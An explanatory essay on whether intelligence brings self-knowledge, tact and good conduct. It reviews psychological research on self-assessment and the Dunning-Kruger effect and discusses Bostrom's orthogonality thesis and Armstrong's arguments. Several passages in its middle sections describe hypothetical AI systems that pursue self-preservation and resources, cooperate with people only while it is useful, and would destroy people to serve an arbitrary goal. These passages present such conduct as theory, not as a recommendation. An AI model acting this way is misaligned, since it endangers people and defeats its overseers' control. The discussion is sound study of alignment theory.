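# Does intelligence bring self-awareness and good conduct? The orthogonality thesis and the evidence from human minds

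## What is being asked: intelligence, its supposed companions, and three senses of "implies"

Intelligence is the mental ability behind reasoning, problem solving and learning. Many people also expect a very intelligent person to know his or her own limits, handle others with some tact and stay out of serious wrongdoing. When a brilliant person does something foolish or cruel, people say that someone so clever ought to have known better. Philosophers have argued over this expectation since antiquity, and psychologists can now check much of it against data. It also matters to the theory of artificial intelligence, where the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake.

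The phrase "ought to have known better" combines three claims about intelligence: that it brings self-knowledge, that it brings social tact, and that it keeps people from doing harm. Each could be true without the others. A successful swindler reads people closely, says exactly the right thing to them, and may know his own strengths and weaknesses fairly well, but he still ruins his victims. A kind and honest doctor may badly overrate her own diagnoses.

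Ordinary ideas of intelligence include self-awareness and good conduct. *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom* (Sternberg, 1985) describes earlier work by Sternberg and his colleagues in which people rated how well various behaviours fit an ideally intelligent person. Laypeople's ratings fell into three clusters: practical problem solving, verbal ability, and a social cluster that included admitting mistakes and accepting others for what they are. In the 1985 study, New Haven residents rated 156 behaviours for how well they fit an ideally intelligent, creative or wise person. The ratings for intelligence and wisdom correlated at .75, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Laypeople rated knowing one's own limitations and acting within them among the behaviours most typical of intelligence.

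Sternberg then gave thirty adults an intelligence test and had them describe themselves on the same behaviours. Those whose self-descriptions resembled the ideally intelligent person tended to score higher (a correlation of .48), but resemblance to the ideally wise person was unrelated to test scores (-.01). The sample was small, and the results relied on self-description. Still, the people of New Haven saw intelligence and wisdom as closely related, while test scores were related only to self-described intelligence.

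### What intelligence tests measure, and what they leave out

People who do well on one kind of mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as arithmetic or puzzles with shapes. General intelligence, or *g*, is what scores on these varied tests have in common. The best-known definition in words comes from *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (Gottfredson, 1994), a newspaper statement that lists reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas and learning quickly from experience. Gottfredson invited 131 researchers to sign it, and 52 did. Of the 48 who replied but declined, seven said they did so because it did not represent the mainstream of the field.

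A typical test item shows a three-by-three grid of abstract shapes with one missing, and the test-taker has to work out what belongs in the gap. Testers compare the person's total score with other people's and express the result as an IQ, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) of 15. The scores follow a bell curve, and about 3% of Americans score above 130.

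*Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) describes human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal by perceiving and thinking. The paper requires a valid test to use tasks that are new to the person and have answers experts agree are right or wrong. This excludes questions such as how to console a grieving friend or whether to report a colleague, which have no such agreed answers. According to Gottfredson's statement, intelligence tests do not measure character or personality and are not intended to.

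The word "maximal" matters too. An IQ test measures what people can do when they try, and many people don't try very often. Gignac and Szodorai cite a correlation of only about .45 between intelligence and typical intellectual engagement, which is roughly how inclined a person is to think in daily life. If intelligent people apply their intelligence so unevenly to intellectual matters, we shouldn't assume that they apply it to their own faults or to other people's feelings.

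Intelligence is different from knowledge and expertise, which are what a person has already learned. A tax lawyer's command of the tax code is expertise. A high IQ would have helped her acquire it, but on Gignac and Szodorai's account, only her ability to handle unfamiliar problems counts as intelligence.

Wisdom is more likely to mislead, because psychologists define it to include good character. Dong, Weststrate and Fournier (2023), in *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research*, report that a group of wisdom researchers settled after 2019 on defining it as morally grounded reasoning about problems that affect other people, with intellectual humility and a wish to balance one's own interests against theirs. Wise people must then, by definition, know their limits and mean well, but whether intelligent people do is an open question. Scores on wisdom measures also correlate only weakly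 with scores on tests of intelligence. In *How to measure wisdom*, a comparison of several wisdom measures, correlations ranged from -.15 to .22 with a test of inductive reasoning and from .12 to .18 with vocabulary.

Intelligence can also mean skill at getting what one wants. In a definition that Gignac and Szodorai discuss, the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter describe it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This is broader than what an IQ test captures, because a person's success in reaching goals also depends on effort, health, money and luck. It depends too on rationality, the habit of forming beliefs and choosing means well, which psychologists treat as partly separate from intelligence. Neither Legg and Hutter's definition nor the psychologists' sets any condition on what the goals should be.

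Some experts have preferred a broader definition of intelligence. In *Human Abilities*, Sternberg and Kaufman write that the specialists Sternberg and Detterman surveyed in 1986 emphasized learning and adapting, but also placed a new emphasis on metacognition, which Sternberg and Kaufman describe as the ability to understand and control oneself. If intelligence includes metacognition, it brings self-knowledge by definition, which tells us nothing about people. The interesting question is whether self-understanding and self-control accompany the narrower ability, *g*.

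### Three senses of "implies"

Someone who says that intelligence implies decency may mean one of three things. The first is a claim of necessity: no possible mind could be highly intelligent without being decent. The second is a claim about a tendency among human beings, that the more intelligent are usually the more decent. The third is a causal claim that making a person more intelligent will make them more decent.

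Height in families shows how a tendency can hold when the necessity and causal claims both fail. In data that Karl Pearson published in 1896, the heights of fathers and sons correlated at .40. Liu, Carlson and Kelley (2019), in *Common language effect size for correlations*, translate this into a 63% chance that a man of above-average height has a son of above-average height. So tall fathers usually have tall sons, but not necessarily, since 37% of them don't. The father's height also doesn't make the son tall. If a surgeon lengthened the man's legs, his future sons would be no taller, because the tendency comes mostly from genes they share.

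The three claims also need different evidence. One brilliant and callous person refutes the necessity claim but not the tendency. A survey of thousands of people can establish the tendency but not its cause. If intelligent people turned out to behave better, the reason might be that a secure and prosperous childhood improves both test scores and conduct. Self-awareness could also raise test scores, rather than the reverse, because a student who knows what she has not understood will study the right chapters and learn more. To settle the causal claim, researchers need something that changes intelligence and nothing else, and such cases are scarce. A zero correlation doesn't rule out a cause either, since a second influence may be cancelling its effect.

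Nearly all the psychological evidence consists of correlations, so it bears most directly on the tendency.

### Reading a correlation

To compute a correlation, a researcher first converts every score to its distance from the average, in standard deviations. An IQ of 130 becomes +2, and an IQ of 85 becomes -1. The researcher then multiplies each person's two converted scores, one for intelligence and one for the other trait, and averages the products to get *r*. If people who are above average on one trait are mostly above average on the other, most of the products are positive and so is *r*. The value of *r* ranges from -1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation.

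Suppose that intelligence and tact correlate at .30 and that both follow the bell curve. Pick two people at random. How often is the more intelligent of them also the more tactful? Wuensch (2015), in the teaching note *CL*, gives the formula, which the psychologist William Dunlap worked out in 1994:

probability = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

With *r* = .30, the arcsine is .305 radians. Dividing by π gives .097, and adding .5 gives an answer of about 60%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. With *r* = .10, the answer is 53%.

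The same correlation can also be used to forecast one person's score. The expected standard score on the second trait is *r* times the standard score on the first. Someone with an IQ of 130 is 2 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, so their forecast for tact is .30 × 2 = .6 standard deviations above the mean, or about the 73rd percentile. That is a respectable advantage, but far below their 98th percentile in intelligence. Individuals also vary widely around the forecast, and about one in four people with an IQ of 130 would still be less tactful than the average person.

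| Correlation (*r*) | More intelligent of two people is also higher on the other trait | Expected percentile on the other trait at IQ 130 | Share of people at IQ 130 who are below average on the other trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| .00 | 50% | 50th | 50% |
| .10 | 53% | 58th | 42% |
| .20 | 56% | 66th | 34% |
| .30 | 60% | 73rd | 26% |
| .50 | 67% | 84th | 12% |

Personality psychologists do not consider a correlation of .30 weak. *Of Anchors & Sails* (Stanek and Ones, 2023), a very large survey of how personality relates to mental ability, uses Funder and Ozer's benchmarks, under which .10 is small, .20 is medium and .30 is large. A small correlation can matter when its effects accumulate over many people and occasions, but it is very little help in predicting what any one intelligent person will be like. Even with a correlation of .30, in about four of every ten pairs of people, the one with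 higher ability scores lower on the other trait.

### Pooled studies, narrow samples and self-report

Correlations of this size are hard to detect in a single study. *Prospective Memory, Personality, and Individual Differences* calculates that researchers need 782 people for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .10, and 194 for one of .20. Many psychological studies are smaller, and some find a link where others find none. A meta-analysis addresses this by putting the results of studies on the same question on a common scale and averaging them, usually giving larger samples more weight. Stanek and Ones, for instance, pooled 128 samples totaling 55,681 people and found that anxious people score very slightly lower on general mental ability (a correlation of -.07).

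A meta-analysis gives both an average result and an estimate of how much results vary after allowing for chance. Stanek and Ones found an average correlation of -.20 between test anxiety and general mental ability, with a standard deviation of .22 across settings. The link may therefore be close to zero in some groups and twice the average in others. Pooling studies also does not correct problems in the underlying research. If journals publish striking results and leave out dull ones, the average will overstate the strength of the link.

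Psychologists often study samples with a narrow range of intelligence, because they test many university students, whom universities have already selected partly for intelligence. According to Gottfredson's statement, graduate students differ little in IQ, so other influences matter more to their performance. A narrow range also shrinks correlations. If the standard deviation of IQ among a university's students were 9 points instead of 15, a correlation of .30 in the general population would fall to about .19 among those students. Statisticians can correct for this when they know how narrow the sample was, but Stanek and Ones corrected their figures only for imprecise tests.

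Selection can also create a correlation. Suppose a college admits students on their grades, which depend on both intelligence and diligence. The less intelligent applicants get in only if they are very diligent. Among the students, the two traits may then be negatively correlated, even if they are unrelated in the general population.

The other recurring problem is how researchers measure the second trait. They can ask people what they are like or watch what they do, and the results often differ. A meta-analysis cited in *Dispositional cognitive effort investment and behavioral demand avoidance* found an average correlation of only .10 between self-control questionnaires and laboratory tasks meant to measure self-control. Vanity explains part of the gap. But a questionnaire also summarises how someone usually behaves over months or years, while a task records a few minutes, often at full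 effort, and the same person may do differently next week. The questionnaire is sometimes the better measure. In *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students*, a study of French pupils from low-income schools, questionnaires predicted behaviour and school results better than the task did, and those filled in by teachers predicted them best.

Self-knowledge is a special case because people who lack it are badly placed to say so. In *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, Double (2025) gave 179 people grid puzzles and a task of judging which of two boxes held more dots, then asked them how well they keep track of their own thinking. People who rated themselves higher solved fewer of the puzzles (-.23). Among the 87 who also stated their confidence after each puzzle, those who rated themselves higher were worse at telling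 their right answers from their wrong ones (-.28). The most refined measures, which Double could compute only for the dot task, showed no relation to the self-ratings. An earlier meta-analysis of 23 studies, which Double cites, found a weak positive link (.22) between questionnaires of this kind and measures taken during a task, so the negative relation may not hold up elsewhere. Even a link of .22 would make self-ratings weak evidence of self-knowledge.

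## The orthogonality thesis and what it says about human minds

The orthogonality thesis covers every mind that could exist, human or otherwise. Bostrom (2012) stated it in *The Superintelligent Will*: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like the bottom and side edges of a sheet of graph paper. If the bottom edge shows intelligence and the side edge shows final goals, nearly every point on the sheet represents a mind that could exist. Bostrom's examples of final goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the decimals of pi forever. Few people would want to do either, but the thesis allows for a highly intelligent mind with one of these as its only final goal.

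A final goal differs from an instrumental goal, which an agent pursues because it helps with something else. Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, gives the example of money, which people want for what it can buy.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Means-ends reasoning is working out which steps would bring about a given result. This definition, like Legg and Hutter's, covers more than an IQ test measures, so IQ is only a rough stand-in for the kind of intelligence the thesis is about.

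Bostrom's definition also places no limits on an agent's goals. He illustrates this with a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about pain in the ordinary way except that he never minds the prospect of pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit considers this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still plan extremely well, for example by booking all his dental work for Tuesdays.

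The thesis has exceptions. A very simple mind can't hold a complicated goal, because it lacks the memory to store the goal and the processing power to act on it. A two-year-old, for example, can't want to reform bankruptcy law. Also, a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid probably won't stay intelligent for long. The limit on simple minds matters more for people. Some forms of concern for others, such as worrying about people who will live three hundred years from now, require some abstract thought, so more intelligent people can have more goals. Some of the additional goals are bad, since scheming to ruin a rival over twenty years also takes abstract thought.

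### Hume on belief and motive

Bostrom compares his thesis with a view that goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will* that "reason alone can never be a motive to any action of the will". Hume said that mathematical reasoning moves nobody by itself. A merchant adds up his account with someone because he wants to know how much he owes. Reasoning about causes and effects changes what we do only if we already care about one of the effects. A woman who learns that a well is contaminated will stop drinking from it if she wants to stay healthy. If she were indifferent between sickness and health, the discovery would not change what she drinks.

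Reason can still correct a desire that rests on a mistake. Hume might want a fruit because he believes it tastes excellent, and once somebody convinces him that it doesn't, he stops wanting it. But if a desire rests on no false belief and the person has chosen suitable means to satisfy it, Hume thinks it isn't contrary to reason. In his most famous example, a man who would rather see the whole world end than suffer a scratch on his finger is not reasoning badly.

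Hume also had an explanation for why reasonable people seem kind. Some desires, including benevolence and kindness to children, are usually so calm that we barely notice them as feelings and mistake them for reason. When a thoughtful man gives up an evening to help a neighbour with her tax return, his friends may attribute to good sense what he did out of goodwill.

In Bostrom's summary, Hume thought that beliefs alone cannot motivate action and that some desire has to join them. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* points out that elsewhere in the same book, Hume seems to let beliefs about coming pleasure and pain cause desires. The claim Bostrom uses is a modern one that philosophers call the Humean theory of motivation. If it is true, it removes an obvious objection to the orthogonality thesis, that very intelligent agents would work out what is right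 and that this belief would move them to do it. Under the Humean theory, they could hold that belief without any desire to act on it.

Some philosophers reject the Humean theory. In an example from *Desire and Motivation*, someone's belief that they are morally obligated to give $200 to Oxfam directly produces a desire to give it. *Belief and Motivation* (2013) defends the related view that rationality requires people to be motivated to do what they believe they have most reason to do.

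Bostrom gives three ways in which the thesis could hold even if the Humean theory is false. First, the agent might have another desire strong enough to override the motivating belief. An accountant may sincerely believe that stealing from clients is wrong, feel the pull of that belief, and steal anyway because he is desperate to pay his gambling debts. Second, intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs with it, so an agent might never come to believe that it ought to help anyone, however intelligent it was. Third, somebody might build a highly intelligent system that has nothing corresponding to beliefs and desires, and still be able to give it any goal they chose.

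The reply about the alien system doesn't apply to people, but the replies about the accountant and the clever person who never forms the moral belief do. These replies don't satisfy everyone. The essay *the domain of orthogonality* argues that if moral truths motivate by themselves, they would rule out a large part of Bostrom's graph.

### Human minds as a small cluster

Bostrom asks readers to imagine a space that contains every possible mind, with similar minds close together. Human minds would form a small, tight cluster. The brains of Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, and Benny Hill, the English television comedian, had the same layered cortex and the same types of neuron. Bostrom suggests that someone who saw the two brains side by side might be unable to tell whose was whose, even though Arendt and Hill seem to us about as different as two people can be. He accepts that differences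 which look small can have large effects.

People are nearly the only minds we have had to deal with, so we judge how much minds can differ by how much people do. Bostrom illustrates the resulting mistake with an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Old science fiction magazine covers sometimes showed a monstrous alien carrying off an attractive woman in a torn dress. The artists apparently didn't consider whether a giant insect would find her attractive. Someone who assumes that any very intelligent being would be curious, modest and kind may be making the same mistake. Bostrom allows that an alien from a social species might resent freeloaders or worry about its reputation, because evolution could have given it such motives, but an artificial mind need not have any of them.

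If human minds fill only a tiny part of the space of possible minds, a correlation among people can't refute the thesis. Suppose psychologists found a correlation of .50 between IQ and kindness. Everyone they tested would have the same type of brain, descend from group-living primates and have been raised by other humans, and any of these might link the two traits in people but not in other minds. A correlation of zero wouldn't prove the thesis either. The narrow range of IQ among university students shrinks correlations, and the narrow range of human minds could similarly hide a relation that would be clear across the whole space.

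A brilliant but callous person disproves the claim that intelligence necessarily brings good conduct, and so bears on the orthogonality thesis more directly than any correlation between the two does. But no number of such people would show that an equally intelligent mind could care only about paperclips.

The size of the space of possible minds also gives the thesis less support than it may seem to. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on an online encyclopedia about AI, includes the argument that such a large space must contain minds with almost any kind of goal, though it says the same argument could be made for any other property of minds. A commenter on Arbital objected that there are infinitely many whole numbers, but none has two different prime factorisations, because a theorem forbids it. Some undiscovered theorem might likewise forbid very intelligent minds from having certain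 goals. To answer this objection, defenders of the thesis need to explain how a mind with a strange goal could come about.

### Armstrong's narrower version

*General Purpose Intelligence*, by Armstrong, then a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, offers such an explanation. Armstrong concedes that the literal thesis is false. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, or wanting to impress people who want the agent to be much less efficient. Other goals are so complicated that an agent might need twenty years each time it checked what its goal was. Armstrong excludes both kinds and argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. He claims only that such minds are possible, not that a mind's intelligence and goals can change freely over time. For agents that people could actually build, he makes the weaker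 claim that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on the final goal.

Armstrong's argument has three steps, which deal with theoretical agents, human-level AI and superhuman AI. AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by computer scientists, is about as good as any agent could be at collecting whatever reward its designer specifies, so the designer gives it a goal by rewarding the outcome he wants. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could carry out the calculations, but Armstrong imagines something like it designing a more modest agent that could exist in our world and would serve the same goal. Anyone who thinks that intelligent agents cannot have some particular goal must say that even this AIXI-like agent would fail to design one that serves it. They must also say that a wealthy and highly motivated human society could not achieve the goal, since Armstrong counts the society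 itself as an intelligent agent. He thinks this second claim contradicts everything we know about human nature.

The argument from AIXI covers fewer goals than it appears to. As Arbital notes, a computable version of AIXI can only have goals about its own sensory input, such as a reward signal, and it would be hard to give it the goal of creating large diamonds in the outside world.

Armstrong's argument about human-level AI relies partly on evidence from humans. A digital copy of a person's brain would have that person's goals, and people have been saints, serial killers, conceptual artists and self-cannibals. To widen the range of possible goals, he imagines a gun to your head. You might put great effort into solving equations or walking a stranger's dogs, although your only real aim would be to stay alive. The gun would not change how intelligent you are. Armstrong proposes combining the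 gunman and the victim in one AI system, which would work towards whatever the gunman part demanded. Jobs can motivate people in a similar but milder way. Some people, he notes, have organised the logistics of genocide for money. These examples show at least that people can use their full abilities for purposes they don't share.

Armstrong considers the thesis most vulnerable when it comes to superhuman AI, because the process that produces such a system might be unable to give it some goals. One opposing view, which he calls "convergence", is that every superintelligence designed by humans would end up with one of a small set of goals. Armstrong replies that designers who wanted some other goal would anticipate this and do everything they could to stop the system's goal from drifting, so convergence would have to happen despite their efforts. He also imagines an AI that only answers questions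 accurately. If we attached it to a human-level AI with any goal we liked, the human-level AI could ask it which action would best achieve that goal, and together they would be a superintelligence with that goal.

"Incompleteness" is the weaker claim that no superintelligence designed by humans could have certain large categories of goals. If true, it would still contradict the thesis, and Armstrong accepts that his argument works less well against it. He argues that his results make the thesis more likely for agents that people could build, but he does not claim to have proved it.

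### What is possible and what is likely

The thesis has two readings. The possibility reading is about which combinations of intelligence and goals can exist. The tendency reading is that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated among the minds that exist or that someone will build. Bostrom's and Armstrong's arguments support only the possibility reading.

Two traits can be strongly correlated even if every combination of them is possible, and uncorrelated even if some combinations never occur. A cook can put any amount of salt into any size of pot, but bigger pots usually get more salt. The second case would arise in a town where people of average intelligence were all either very kind or very cruel, while the least and most intelligent were all middling. Intelligence and kindness would have zero correlation there, but none of the most intelligent people would be very kind or very cruel.

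The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, but the word "orthogonal" can lead readers to think the two tend to be unrelated, because statisticians often use it for uncorrelated variables. People who explain the thesis sometimes encourage this reading. Dung defines "orthogonal" as "independent". *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes intelligence and ultimate wants as varying separately.

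Armstrong opens his paper with a list of famous scientists, among them the humane Darwin, the vindictive Newton and Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's wartime experiments on prisoners. He takes the list as a hint that high intelligence has little effect on ethics, but hand-picked names are poor evidence for a claim about a tendency. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's opposite impression, that very few great scientists supported Nazi Germany. However, many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish and had lost their posts, so their departure is weak evidence that intelligence gave them moral insight. Ishii alone is enough to support the possibility reading, because his case shows that a capable scientist can be monstrous.

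The AI researcher Nora Belrose, who discussed the thesis with the philosopher Lance Bush in *Deconstructing Bostrom's Classic Argument for AI Doom* (2024), has accused Bostrom of treating what is possible as probable in his later book *Superintelligence*. He is fairly careful in the 2012 paper, where he notes that the thesis makes most combinations of intelligence and goals logically possible, but doesn't imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal. He also says that a superintelligence that cared only about the decimals of pi would probably be easier to build than one that valued human welfare, a claim about likelihood that needs separate evidence.

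Even if the thesis is only about possibility, it is worth stating, mainly because many people believe the opposite. Armstrong finds it "surprisingly common" for people to argue that any sufficiently intelligent being would have to behave morally. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, the thesis is meant to answer the intuition that a superintelligence would see that a goal was boring or pointless and choose a better one. Müller and Cannon explain that the argument that AI could threaten humanity requires the premise that a superintelligent AI is not necessarily ethical, and a claim about possibility is enough to support that premise. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also states the thesis modestly, saying that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal.

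*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues instead that intelligence and values were never separate. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. The paper concludes that stories about a paperclip-making superintelligence are highly unrealistic. Its premise is plausible for animals and people, and a good reason to doubt the tendency reading for minds that evolved. But the history of the minds we know can't rule out other kinds of mind.

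### Capacities, final goals and conduct

The orthogonality thesis concerns only the relation between intelligence and final goals, which are things that a mind wants. Concern for others is a final goal, but self-knowledge and tact are abilities, so the thesis leaves open whether intelligent people know themselves or get on well with others.

There is some reason to expect intelligent people to understand themselves and other people. Someone who is good at prediction in general ought to be able to predict how a colleague will take a criticism, or whether she herself will finish a report by Friday. Bostrom argues that better reasoning and more information would help agents with many different goals, which gives them a reason to seek both. But he also lists reasons an agent might forgo knowledge. It takes time and effort to acquire, we can often rely on other people's expertise, and some of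 us would rather not know certain things. He also allows that an agent could be extremely intelligent without reasoning well in every domain. The orthogonality thesis is compatible with a brilliant physicist knowing how he comes across at dinner or having no idea.

If the thesis is right, though, no level of intelligence guarantees concern for others. *If Anyone Builds It* describes an imaginary AI that wants only to make tiny cubes of titanium. It could predict exactly which jokes people would find funny and get top marks in an ethics exam, but its actions would still depend only on what produced the most cubes. Dung likewise accepts that a superintelligence might know which goals are morally right, but argues that it would usually have no reason to adopt them, because changing its goal would get in the way of achieving the one it already had. Humans can also understand people without caring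 about them, as a swindler does when he reads his victims closely.

Final goals are harder to identify in people than in hypothetical machines. Bostrom observes that we often don't know precisely what ours are, and that we sometimes change them on purpose. For example, someone who decides to have a child may not like children much, but can predict that they will come to value this child for its own sake. Psychologists can't observe final goals directly, so they have to infer them from evidence such as how compassionate people say they are or how they share money.

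Good conduct can come from concern or from calculation. One landlord repairs a boiler quickly because he doesn't want his tenants to be cold, and another because he has worked out that well-kept flats are easier to let. Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is a general version of the second landlord's reasoning. Some instrumental goals help with so many final goals that intelligent agents will probably pursue them whatever they ultimately want. Bostrom's examples include staying in existence and acquiring resources, and Armstrong adds the ability to cooperate with agents of similar ability. Few people can get far without help from others, so even a thoroughly selfish person has good reason to keep promises and control his temper, and an intelligent one is more likely to see this.

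Conduct of this kind lasts only as long as it is useful to the agent. Armstrong notes that an AI skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating once doing so no longer served its purpose. In Bostrom's example, an agent devoted to calculating the decimals of pi works peacefully alongside people until it expects to calculate more decimals by destroying the people. Similarly, the two landlords would be easier to tell apart if their tenants were too frightened to complain and too poor to move.

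The same difficulty affects the evidence on intelligence and crime. If intelligent people commit fewer crimes, they may care more about their potential victims, or they may just see more clearly what they would lose if convicted. To find out which, researchers need to observe people who could gain from doing wrong and believe that nobody will know.

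## Knowing one's own abilities

Self-assessment accuracy is how closely a person's estimate of an ability or trait matches an independent measure of it. To study it for intelligence, psychologists ask people how intelligent they think they are and compare their answers with their test scores. The comparison can show whether people who rate themselves higher tend to score higher, and whether intelligent people judge themselves more accurately than others do. A modest correlation between self-estimates and scores is not enough to answer the second question, because it could mean that everyone has a little self-knowledge, or that able people have a lot and everyone else has none.

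### Do self-estimates track ability?

People's estimates of their own intelligence match their measured intelligence only loosely. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2024), the largest meta-analysis on the subject, covers 115 samples with 36,833 people and finds a correlation of .30 between self-assessed and measured intelligence. If two people rate their own intelligence, the one who gives the higher rating will therefore have the higher measured score about 60% of the time.

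Earlier reviews found nearly the same correlation. Freund and Kasten's 2012 meta-analysis put it at .33. Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, averaged the results of 22 meta-analyses on abilities ranging from sport to medicine and got .29. The reviews share data, which makes their agreement a little less impressive. The 2024 meta-analysis took its pre-2011 results from Freund and Kasten, whose review is also one of Zell and Krizan's 22.

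The correlation isn't higher partly because people get little feedback on many abilities, such as rotating shapes in their heads, even over a lifetime. In Zell and Krizan's list, self-estimates were most accurate for skill in a foreign or second language (.63), where learners soon find out whether others understand them. They were least accurate for nonverbal skills such as reading other people's expressions (.09), where we seldom learn that we guessed wrong. Within intelligence, people judge their numerical ability best. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* suggests that this is because everyday sums, such as splitting a restaurant bill, show people how they compare with their friends.

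Students also judged their own intelligence more accurately than the general public did. This is surprising because students differ less in intelligence, and a narrower range lowers the correlation between self-estimates and measured intelligence. The feedback from years of marks and exams may have more than offset this effect.

People also judge their abilities more accurately when the question is specific. A basketball player can estimate how often he makes a free throw more accurately than how athletic he is. Across seven meta-analyses that compared the two kinds of question, Zell and Krizan found an average correlation between self-assessments and performance of .28 for specific questions and .18 for general ones. A vague question lets people choose a flattering definition. In *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?*, Hofer, Mraulak and colleagues (2022) tested 281 people, most of them university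 students, on verbal, numerical and spatial problems. Participants' estimates of their general intelligence correlated at .29 with their score in their best area, but only .12 with their score in their worst. This difference may not be reliable, because it was smaller and no longer statistically significant among participants with the most uneven scores.

People rate their own ability hardly any more accurately after taking a test than before, even though they have just seen how hard they found it. Zell and Krizan report that self-ratings correlate with performance at .29 when made after the task and .27 when made before. They point to research in which people who already thought they were bad at something found the task harder than others who scored just as well. If people's opinion of their ability affects how hard a test feels, taking the test won't do much to correct that opinion.

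The correlation is weak partly because the measurements are crude. Most of the results in the 2024 meta-analysis relied on a single question about intelligence. In *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025) used 18 tests that 4,429 British children took at ages 5, 10 and 16, and seven questions about how clever or how good at schoolwork they thought they were. They found a correlation of .50 between the test results and the self-ratings. People may therefore know their own abilities better than a correlation of .30 suggests, but even at .50, the more confident of two people is the less able one about a third of the time.

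A correlation also shows only whether people rank themselves correctly, so it does not detect any error that everyone shares. If every driver in a town overrated their driving by the same amount, the correlation between self-rating and skill would be perfect. Hofer and colleagues cite a survey in which 65% of Americans thought they were more intelligent than average. In the British data, self-ratings rose with measured ability equally steeply for girls and boys, but girls rated themselves about 0.3 standard deviations lower than boys of the same ability.

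### The Dunning-Kruger effect

*Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) makes the best-known claim about who judges their own abilities badly. It argues that people who are bad at something often lack the knowledge they would need to notice. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it and won't see the mistake when rereading the sentence.

Kruger and Dunning ran four studies with Cornell undergraduates. In one, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were and were scored on how well their ratings agreed with those of a panel of professional comedians. The other studies used tests of grammar and logic. The students also guessed their percentile among their fellow students. Across the studies, students who scored in the bottom quarter were on average at the 12th percentile but guessed that they were at the 62nd. Those in the top quarter guessed too low. In the grammar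 study, for example, they were on average at the 89th percentile and put their performance at the 70th.

Scientific American has pointed out that the results look less dramatic as plain scores. On a logic test with 20 questions, the bottom quarter answered about 10 correctly and the top quarter about 17, but both groups guessed about 14. The weakest students overestimated their scores by about four questions and the strongest underestimated theirs by about three, so neither group had much idea how it had done.

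These studies measured skill at particular tasks, not intelligence, so they don't show that stupid people are too stupid to know it, as the popular version claims. A Cornell student in the bottom quarter for grammar is probably well above the national average in intelligence, and may have had poor English teachers. Kruger and Dunning also limited their claim to areas where doing well depends mostly on knowledge. Basketball depends heavily on physical ability, and they doubted that many of their readers would challenge Michael Jordan to a game.

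### How the pattern can arise without any difference in insight

Much of the Dunning-Kruger pattern would appear even if everyone had the same insight into their own abilities, because of regression to the mean. When two measures are imperfectly correlated, people who are extreme on one are usually less extreme on the other. People with very low test scores, for example, will usually rate themselves low, but not as low as they scored.

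Suppose that self-rated and measured intelligence correlate at .30 for everybody, and that both follow the bell curve. A person at the 10th percentile of measured intelligence is 1.28 standard deviations below average. That person's predicted self-rating is .30 × -1.28, or -.38 standard deviations, which is about the 35th percentile. For a person at the 90th percentile, the predicted self-rating is +.38 standard deviations, or about the 65th percentile. Both predicted self-ratings are about 25 percentile points away from the person's measured intelligence.

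Now suppose everyone also overrates themselves by half a standard deviation. The forecasts become +.12 and +.88, which are about the 55th and 81st percentiles. The less able person's forecast is now 45 points too high, and the more able person's is 9 points too low. Both have the same insight, since we used the same correlation and the same overrating for each, but anyone who saw only the two errors would think the less able person was far less self-aware.

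| | Self-rating of a person at the 10th percentile | Self-rating of a person at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| No shared error | 35th | 65th |
| Everyone overrates themselves by half a standard deviation | 55th | 81st |
| Everyone underrates themselves by half a standard deviation | 19th | 45th |

Kruger and Dunning knew about regression to the mean. They replied that if it were the whole explanation, the top quarter would have misjudged themselves as much as the bottom quarter did. In fact, the bottom quarter's errors were nearly four times as large. This answers regression alone, but it fails if people also overrate themselves, as Joachim Krueger (a different psychologist from Justin Kruger) and Mueller objected in 2002. In the example, the less able person's error is five times the more able person's.

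The bottom row of the table offers a test of the argument. If people underrated themselves, the least able should look the most self-aware. Hofer and colleagues happened to find such a case. Their participants estimated their numerical intelligence at an average IQ of 103, but their tests put it at 113. The lowest quarter judged themselves about right, and the other three quarters guessed too low.

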